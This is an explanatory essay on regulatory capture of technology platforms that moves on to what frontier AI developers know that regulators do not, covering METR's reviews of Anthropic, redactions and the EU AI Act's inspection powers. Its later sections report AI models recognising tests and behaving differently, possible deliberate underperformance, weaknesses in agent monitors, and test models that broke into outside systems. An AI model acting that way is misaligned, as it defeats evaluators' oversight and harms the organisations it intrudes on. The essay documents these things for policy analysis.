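Evidence of motive is easily mistaken for proof of capture. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while barely supervising the railways, and to come to share the railways' view. Scholars have long cited the letter as evidence of capture, but it records only what one interested observer predicted.

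Historical research has weakened another classic case of capture, the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Scholars later attributed the refusal to existing stations that wanted to keep competitors out. According to Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, a new look at the record found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

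Hardly any case passes the full test. Carpenter and Moss think that the Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's own examples, comes closest, but they find industry's role hard to prove even there. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real capture, because they consider false accusations the more common mistake. That choice favors platforms, because the best evidence of a company's intent is in its own files. A judge had to order Apple to produce documents before anyone could prove what it had intended.

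Reiss (2014) would narrow the accusation further, and objects to calling a close relationship between a regulator and an industry "capture" because doing so condemns the relationship in advance and hides its possible benefits.

### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss also separate two degrees of capture by their effect on the public. Under strong capture, people would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but people are still better off than without it.

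Moss and Carpenter express this as arithmetic. Let B be a rule's benefits, K its costs and C the loss that capture causes. If a rule is worth having whenever its benefits exceed its costs, capture is weak when C is smaller than B − K and strong when C is larger.

Suppose a privacy rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, and companies win exemptions that cost the public 50. The rule still leaves the public better off by 10, so the capture is weak, even though the exemptions removed most of the rule's net benefit. If another rule has benefits of 45 and costs of 40, exemptions that cost the public only 10 make the rule a net loss of 5, so the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and weak capture common.

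The right remedy depends on the kind of capture. Stigler's followers often recommended abolishing a captured regulation, which makes sense when incumbents use it to keep competitors out. Platforms' critics usually complain instead that companies have weakened rules meant to restrain them, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". Abolishing those rules would give the companies more of what they wanted, so a severe case calls for an effective replacement.

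A lenient decision proves neither degree of capture. It doesn't show who caused the leniency, and without estimates of the rule's benefits and costs, nobody can tell whether the public would be better off without the rule. In the political scientist Nolan McCarty's model of complex industries, even honest officials can make decisions that favour the companies, because they need specialised information that only the companies have. Those decisions may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

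Suppose, with invented figures, that industry has captured one agency in ten. Captured agencies decide leniently 90 percent of the time, and the others do so 40 percent of the time because they lack evidence, money or confidence that they would win in court. After one lenient decision, the chance that the agency is captured rises from 10 percent to 20 percent. Three such decisions in a row would raise it to 56 percent if they were independent. But decisions by one agency depend on the same budget, the same courts and often the same officials, so three in a row are weaker evidence of capture than that.

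### Who gained from the GDPR?

Asking who benefited from a rule, as critics often do, can be a misleading test of capture. Google and Facebook were two of the most obvious targets of Europe's privacy law, but they gained ground on their smaller competitors when it took effect.

Websites hire outside companies to sell advertisements, count visitors or supply videos, and a visitor's browser contacts these vendors when it loads a page. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used these contacts to identify the vendors of more than 27,000 popular websites. They scanned the sites' home pages just before the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018 and 13 more times by early December, always appearing to be a visitor in France.

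Within a week the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, a drop of 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep big vendors than small ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, mostly because of services owned by Google and Facebook. The increase did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites, rather than their users, chose which vendors to keep.

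A large vendor can gain market share without winning new customers. If it holds 40 of 100 contracts and website owners cancel 15 contracts with small vendors, its share rises from 40 to 47 percent. A website owner worried about fines has reason to keep the vendor with the better product or the larger legal department, whatever lawmakers wanted.

By the end of 2018, the overall number of vendors and their concentration had returned to their earlier levels. But in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, sites cut the number of vendors they used by 24 percent in the first week and were still using 6 percent fewer in December than at the start. Concentration among advertising vendors rose by 25 percent and was still up 6 percent in December.

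Johnson and colleagues can't establish why the effect faded. The GDPR covers any site that targets people in the EU, so they had no clean group of unaffected sites for comparison, and they had only one scan from before the deadline. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so even though vendor use returned to its old level, it may have stayed below where it would have been without the GDPR. Sites may also have relaxed their compliance because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. The researchers did not observe prices, so they could not tell whether the larger vendors used their position to charge more.

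Evidence from phone apps points to a larger and longer effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as steeply, so the law also kept out apps that people would have wanted. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

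Janßen and colleagues used these figures to model the market's long-run state, in which the lower rate of entry cuts the value users get from apps by 32 percent. That estimate depends on the model and leaves out any gains in users' privacy. The surviving apps did become less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend. Here too, the law's worldwide reach made unaffected apps hard to find, so the law's effect would be hard to separate from that of any other change in Google's app store at the same time.

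Fixed compliance costs can explain much of this pattern, even if regulators favoured no one. A €50,000 compliance cost is half the revenue of a developer that earns €100,000, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns €100 million. Large technology companies had also opposed much of the draft GDPR. In 2013 a project called LobbyPlag showed that members of the European Parliament had copied amendments from industry papers, including Amazon's. Dickinson warns that laws aimed at particular technologies both entrench incumbents and invite capture. The GDPR studies support his point about incumbents, but the companies that gained had not asked for the rule that helped them.

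### Britain's competition authority gets a new chair

On 21 January 2025 the British government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), with Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business until 2020. The government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) called Bokkerink's departure a resignation and quoted the business secretary's wish for regulators to make "pro-business decisions". The BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* reported that ministers had forced him out because they doubted that the CMA focused enough on growth. City AM's *Ousted CMA chair Bokkerink defends tenure* reported that he later defended his support for growth and for independence from "political intervention".

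The new chair soon faced a decision about cloud computing, the rented computing power on which most online services run. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* ended in July 2025 by recommending that the agency prioritise investigating Amazon and Microsoft, which each receive up to 40 percent of British spending on cloud services. After such an investigation, the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" and impose binding rules on it.

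Members of Parliament questioned Gurr in February 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority*, 2026). He said he had sold all his Amazon shares when he became interim chair, and that he wanted as much business investment as possible, provided it did not reduce competition or harm consumers. When members pointed out that the CMA had blocked no mergers in 2025, Gurr replied that it had blocked one in 2024 and one already in 2026, and that these numbers were too small to show a trend. The government then confirmed him for five years.

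Gurr stood aside from the cloud decision, and another director chaired the board's meeting that March. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the board chose to investigate Microsoft's business software but not Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. Both companies had offered to lower their charges for moving data to competitors and to make their clouds work better with others, and the board promised to review their progress after six months. The law firm Macfarlanes called the outcome a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026).

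An investigation of Microsoft and none of Amazon is roughly what one would expect if Gurr had tilted the CMA towards his old employer. But the board's stated reasons also explain this result. The cloud inquiry had also criticised Microsoft for charging Amazon and Google far more for some software than it charged its own cloud customers, and Microsoft had made no material progress on that.

A recusal removes one person from one decision, but the economist Tommaso Valletti worries more about a chair's influence over an agency's priorities and its willingness to intervene (quoted in Yan, 2026, *Inside ex-Amazon Exec's Appointment to UK Competition Watchdog*). Kip Meek, who had led the cloud inquiry, left a year early because of concerns about the CMA's independence and the lack of progress since his report. But the CMA was also short of money. Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair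 highlights the political tightrope* (2026) reports that the unit enforcing the new digital rules had shrunk by 16 percent to 62 people, when the CMA had planned for 200.

Whether the change of chair counts as capture depends first on how we define the public interest. An elected government announced that growth came first and told the regulator so in writing. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to be capture than a regulator's own retreat, because voters can judge the politicians for it. A welfare economist could reply that ministers misjudged the public interest and that weaker competition will leave people poorer, but such a mistake would not by itself show that ministers had been captured.

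No public evidence shows that Amazon or any other company asked for Bokkerink's removal or Gurr's appointment, but companies had chances to make their views known. *Former Amazon Boss Takes Charge of UK Antitrust Strategy* (Yan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president called Britain "bad for business" after the CMA blocked a large purchase in 2023. Peter Kyle, the minister who later proposed Gurr as permanent chair, had 28 meetings with people linked to the technology sector in six months while he was technology secretary. Gurr's business background is weaker evidence of capture, since Bokkerink also came from business, at the Boston Consulting Group.

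### Threats from Washington

A regulator may also hold back because it fears retaliation from a foreign government. In February 2025 President Trump told his officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules burdened American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That September the European Commission reportedly delayed a fine on Google's advertising business for several days because the EU's trade commissioner had objected. It then fined Google €2.95 billion, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day.

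Carpenter and Moss describe several routes to capture. In one, a regulator wants to serve the public but retreats because an industry threatens political or legal retaliation. Trade threats fit this description only if the companies were behind them. Mark Zuckerberg said publicly in January 2025 that Meta would work with Trump to push back against governments that were going after American companies, which is unusually open evidence of intent. But Trump had his own reasons to dislike foreign taxes on American business, and he was threatening tariffs over many other issues.

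These threats came too late to explain the earlier cases. They came twelve years after the FTC closed its Google inquiry, and years after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) drafted its mildest decisions. Bokkerink lost his post a month before Trump issued the order on digital rules, although British ministers seeking American investment could have anticipated it.

### Four cases against the standard

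| Case | Shift away from the public interest | Industry action and intent | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC closes its Google inquiry, 2013 | Likely, though the FTC's lawyers and economists disagreed at the time | Google cultivated officials; no proof that this changed the outcome | Mistaken forecasts, fear of losing in court |
| Irish privacy decisions, 2021 to 2023 | Yes, by the judgment of other EU regulators | Meetings with Facebook about its legal argument | Small budget, caution, a sincere reading of the law |
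| Google's EU remedies, from 2017 | Yes, if competitors' lost traffic is the measure | Google designed remedies that suited it | Limits set by a court, the Commission's lack of technical knowledge |
| New chair at the CMA, 2025 | Disputed | None made public | Growth policy, shrinking staff |

In the FTC's case, there is evidence of industry action. The *Washington Post* reported in 2014 that Google had quietly helped a centre at George Mason University plan a May 2012 conference on internet search and competition, and had suggested officials to invite. FTC economists and lawyers attended while their agency was investigating Google. But nobody has shown that the conference changed anyone's mind. The economists' mistaken forecasts and the commissioners' poor prospects in court can explain why the FTC closed the investigation, even if the conference had no effect. The 2024 judgment against Google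 suggests that the FTC's lawyers were right, though the judge had evidence from the following decade.

Google's European remedies are an odd fit for the intent requirement. Google obviously chose the versions that cost it least, but a company that complies as cheaply as it can has not necessarily steered its regulator. The Commission let Google choose partly because a 2007 court ruling had restricted outside monitors, and partly because Google understood its own systems far better than any official could. Even after fining Google over advertising in 2025, the Commission gave it 60 days to propose its own solution. Agrell and Gautier's model of soft capture describes this better than any explanation based on favours.

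### The best argument on each side

Ireland offers the most serious case for capture. The benchmark for judging its regulator comes from other regulators rather than a campaign group, and those regulators' objections raised the total of three fines at least nineteenfold.

The campaign group noyb reported in 2021 that Facebook and the DPC had met ten times about Facebook's plan to base personalised advertising on a contract instead of consent. It then published documents that, by its account, showed the DPC pressing other regulators to accept such contracts. The DPC later went to court over an order to investigate Meta further, and the government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as a commissioner. Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but capture would explain them all. The lack of a document proving intent is weak evidence against capture when the companies decide which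 records to keep, as Google did with its chats.

One reason to doubt capture is that the companies are contesting nearly all the DPC's large fines, which would be odd if the regulator favoured them. The DPC also defended its reading of the law openly, and after the European Data Protection Board rejected that reading, other regulators found less to object to in the DPC's decisions. That looks more like a cautious agency learning what the law required than one protecting the companies. Ireland also had its own reason to be lenient, because the companies bring it jobs and tax revenue, and a government can act on that without being lobbied. Ireland was not the only country short of resources either. In a survey by the Board, 21 of 30 national authorities reported having too few staff and too little money and technical equipment.

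The way these cases were chosen also weakens the evidence for capture. Critics picked these four because the outcomes disappointed them, and any large set of honest agencies would produce a few such outcomes. The same agencies have also been tough on platforms. The FTC sued Facebook, and the Commission fined Google.

On the public evidence, none of the four cases meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. Ireland comes closest, and it is reasonable to suspect weak capture there. The FTC's decision to close its case looks like a mistake by a divided agency, the European remedies like the result of legal limits and ignorance, and the British appointment like a policy that voters can reverse. These problems call for different responses. More staff would help an agency that cannot get through its files, but would do little for one whose officials already see the law as the company does. In Ireland,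 the outcome changed because other regulators had the power to overrule the DPC.

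## What do frontier AI developers know that regulators do not?

In several of the platform cases, officials' ignorance explained a lenient outcome at least as well as capture did. Officials who oversee frontier AI developers have even more to be ignorant of. Some public bodies test models by agreement with the companies, and newer laws let others demand documents, but the developers alone hold most of the evidence:

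- Developers use models internally before the public hears of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November.
- They keep most of their training data and methods secret, including how much computing power each stage of training takes.
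- They know how far their own staff rely on AI. Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), but outsiders cannot check that figure.
- They run many of their tests in private. Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities combines hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* warns that its scores are not directly comparable with public ones.
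- They are usually the first to learn of incidents, though not always promptly. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had overlooked a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months.
- They alone know what they spend on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported the next year, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received it.

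Much of the public evidence about how this information matters comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR is not a regulator and cannot compel companies to share information, but Anthropic has given it data that almost no other outsider has seen. The difference between what METR learned from that data and what Anthropic published gives a rough minimum for what an official would miss by reading only the published documents.

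### METR's reviews from October 2025 to May 2026

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and it has asked METR to check several of them. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the passages it planned to remove, so METR could judge whether the removals would mislead a reader. METR thought the removals were justified on balance. It also warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that was trying to game the review.

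Anthropic again shared an unredacted report when it assessed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one.

METR was more critical in May. The section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of taking over research in some field and causing a catastrophe. METR (2026) judged that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff use of the model, and METR thought the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one,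 an error that a reader of the published summary could hardly have caught. Its argument also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research long before it could do all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. The lack of public reports is useful evidence when many people outside the company can use a model, but it is almost no evidence when the model exists only inside the company.

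The published section contained no redactions for METR to comment on. However, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, none of which readers could examine. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left this material out. Unlike a redaction, an omission from a summary is not visible to readers.

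### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. That is roughly six months of one person's time, far less than the 40-person technical committee at Microsoft had. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

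For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied measurements from each stage of training, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. Most of the staff on the project concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, and they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

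The main evidence was Anthropic's capability index. METR fitted a line to the scores over time, allowed its slope to change in October 2025, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year before the change and 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's index, including unreleased models |
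| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same ratio under other reasonable ways of analysing the data |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's own published ratio, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.4 | The ratio when METR included models from all developers |
| About 12 | How much more productive Anthropic's staff thought AI made them |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was 1.9, rather than the 1.7 Anthropic had published, because METR included models the company had not released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better versions of itself), the blogger Zvi argued that someone looking only at public models could still have made a case that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up.

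Lengthening release delays can make a company's progress look slower than it is, even when every public score is accurate. Suppose a company's best model improves by 20 points a year, and the company now releases models five months after finishing them, up from two months a year ago. The past year's public releases then cover only nine months of progress, or 15 points, so the company appears to be improving a quarter more slowly than it is. If the delay had stayed constant, the public scores would have lagged but still shown the true rate of improvement.

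METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October. The staff's own estimates are poor support for this because they came from informal polls on the company's chat system, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even accurate answers would describe individual productivity rather than the company's. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

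Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, had tried in July to work out the speed-up from a published figure on the company's code output. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and cannot replace any of the other work, code output can at most double, however fast AI writes it. A larger increase would then mean either that the other work has sped up too or that people are producing more code for each useful result. It is impossible to tell which from one published number, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his model.

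Access reduced these uncertainties but did not remove them. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further. It found no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

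### A figure just below two

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time the company reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

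METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly have passed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

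The public wording was accurate if the estimate was, much as Facebook's total of 886 German complaints may have been accurate. But readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. An estimate of 1.2 would be well below the threshold, whereas at 1.97, if the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, there is nearly an even chance that the company has already crossed it. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance by an amount outsiders cannot calculate.

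KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. This finding does not amount to an accusation of concealment, since Anthropic itself gave METR the private figures that showed the public wording to be weak. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

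### What Anthropic removed

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR could also freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Earlier redactions had mattered much less. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out some details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of this affected its conclusions. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long pilot assessment of AI agents used inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where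 it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them more fully in remarks reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

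METR thought the missing evidence was a serious loss for readers. Much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. Readers could not assess that evidence, compare it with other sources or draw their own conclusions, so they had to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR thought ideal. For example, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

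McCandlish's argument is serious, because publishing a method that speeds up research would help rivals as much as it would inform regulators. But the same redaction would also protect a company from embarrassment, and readers cannot tell which motive is behind it. METR's freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion is some reassurance. Giving officials a confidential version would address the danger from rivals, but the public would still be unable to check officials' conclusions.

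### How the gap differs from the platforms' gap

Like the platforms, frontier developers hold the only copies of the relevant data, call much of it a trade secret, and decide which outsiders may see it. METR's access, like the use of CrowdTangle, has depended on the companies' consent. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic widened that access in October by letting METR researchers into internal systems much as it would its own employees.

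The greatest difference from earlier platform regulation is that AI developers often do not know the answers themselves. Facebook's engineers knew whether the company could match WhatsApp accounts, and Apple's managers knew what their commission would do to developers. Anthropic has to test its newest model to find out what it can do, and models now score so close to the maximum on its best tests of research ability that the results no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. Laffont and Tirole's model of regulation assumes a firm that knows its own technology and wants to hide it. Fines for false answers work on such a firm, but they cannot reveal a fact that nobody has found. The closest platform parallel is Microsoft's undocumented protocols, which took years of engineering to document.

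Uber built a tool to identify officials and show them fake cars in its app. An AI model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently, without anyone at the company intending it. METR found in 2025 that GPT-5 sometimes identified a task as a test in its written reasoning, and occasionally named METR. That year, Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

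Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 scenarios of a safety test. An evaluator could then be about 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 3 in 1,000 similar situations. But if the model recognised 900 of the scenarios as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. To find out how many it recognised, the evaluator needs to read the model's reasoning, which the developer controls, and to know whether that reasoning is a reliable guide. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. METR took further confidence from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", so its inspection relied partly on the developer's self-report.

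AI companies also change faster than the platforms did. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July. METR published its review 16 weeks later, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more models. That review was quick compared with the work of the Irish regulator, which took two years to draft its WhatsApp decision. A finding about a particular model can be out of date before a regulator has checked it, so inspecting the company's methods for testing and guarding its models may be more useful than inspecting any one model.

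Disclosure is also more dangerous for AI developers than for platforms. Platforms have long argued that revealing how they rank pages or remove spam would help spammers. For AI developers, this objection covers more of what an official would want to know. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found new weaknesses in both. Publishing those weaknesses before the companies fixed them would show an attacker, or perhaps a model, how to escape the monitoring. Attackers also target evaluators. They stole one of METR's access keys for publicly available models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

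### What one company's openness cannot show

Some AI companies, unlike most of the platforms, have invited outside scrutiny. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming information in August. Officials cannot readily draw conclusions from such disclosures about the companies that reveal less.

Economists have an argument that voluntary disclosure eventually exposes even the riskiest company. In a simple example, four companies have true risk scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the public assumes that any silent company has the average score of the silent companies. That average is 3 at first, so the companies at 1 and 2 gain by publishing their scores. The average for the remaining two is then 4.5, so the company at 3 publishes too, and everyone can infer that the last one is at 6.

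The argument holds only if each company knows its own score and can publish it without much difficulty or harm, and if the public can trust the result. None of these conditions holds well for frontier AI. A careful company may stay silent because its evidence would help rivals, and a careless one because it has never measured the risk, so silence alone doesn't show which kind of company it is.

A company's reasons for inviting review also affect what it lets reviewers see. Anthropic's assessment appeared while the company was preparing to go public, and news of rapid progress may both worry officials and attract investors. The timing is not evidence that Anthropic wanted a particular result, and the company had begun the work earlier in the year. But a company might welcome scrutiny of how fast it is progressing and still refuse scrutiny of its safety spending.

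METR's estimate also covers only Anthropic. The ratio for all developers was 1.4, possibly because others were accelerating less. METR saw two other possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Choosing between these explanations requires internal data from the other companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the four-company pilot, but it examined a different risk. SpaceXAI and all Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, were absent, which could mean that they refused or that METR never asked.

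## What can public bodies now demand to see?

METR saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic allowed it to. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to demand similar access, and to fine a company that refuses or gives false answers. American officials have fewer powers to question AI developers, although in June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a model off the market within days.

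### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers every company that supplies a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of tasks. According to the European Commission, these companies must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have further duties. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, so officials should hear of it before the public does.

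The Act gives little detail on how to do all this. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most advanced models, and agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

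### The power to look inside

The AI Office can begin with an informal dialogue, then request documents and information by a set date. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a risk to the whole EU, it can examine the model itself. A panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt a request or an examination.

*Article 92* allows the European Commission to appoint outside experts and obtain source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and extends this access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and the computers that run it. Inspectors can have "all levels of access granted to employees".

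The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging of inspectors' activity. A developer could otherwise use the logs to see which questions inspectors asked and train its next model to answer them well. Uber's app used account data to recognise officials. Switching off the logs guards against something similar, but it cannot stop a model from detecting signs that it is being tested.

When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in the past 12 months. This is a sensible safeguard, but the few organisations that know how to test frontier models, including METR, learned by working with developers. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that few independent evaluators are qualified for the job.

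Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the same maximum fine for giving a false answer or refusing access as for breaking a safety duty, at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When Facebook gave false answers about WhatsApp, the maximum fine was 1 percent of turnover.

A company may save money by lying if a truthful answer would reveal a breach that carries the maximum fine of 3 percent. If the Commission can fine the lie separately by the same amount, an exposed lie costs twice as much as the truth, so lying pays only if the chance of exposure is below one half. If the ceiling for the lie were 1 percent, lying would pay at any chance below three quarters. If the 3 percent cap covers the breach and the lie together, lying adds nothing to the fine and pays whenever exposure is less than certain. The wording of Article 101 allows either separate fines or a combined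 cap, though the Commission did fine Facebook separately for each of its two false answers.

### The first four months

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal dialogue as a "first tool of choice" that would continue after August. But the AI Office sent its first formal requests within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

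Two incidents that became public in July made the safety questions somewhat more urgent. During a test, two OpenAI models created more than 700 agents, which together broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems.

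OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in October in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office had judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the office sent more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

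Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

The companies also have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this puts the tests out of the Commission's reach. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission a counterargument, although neither company meant its tests to reach the real world. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο»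 OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's new powers do not cover internal testing of developers' newest models.

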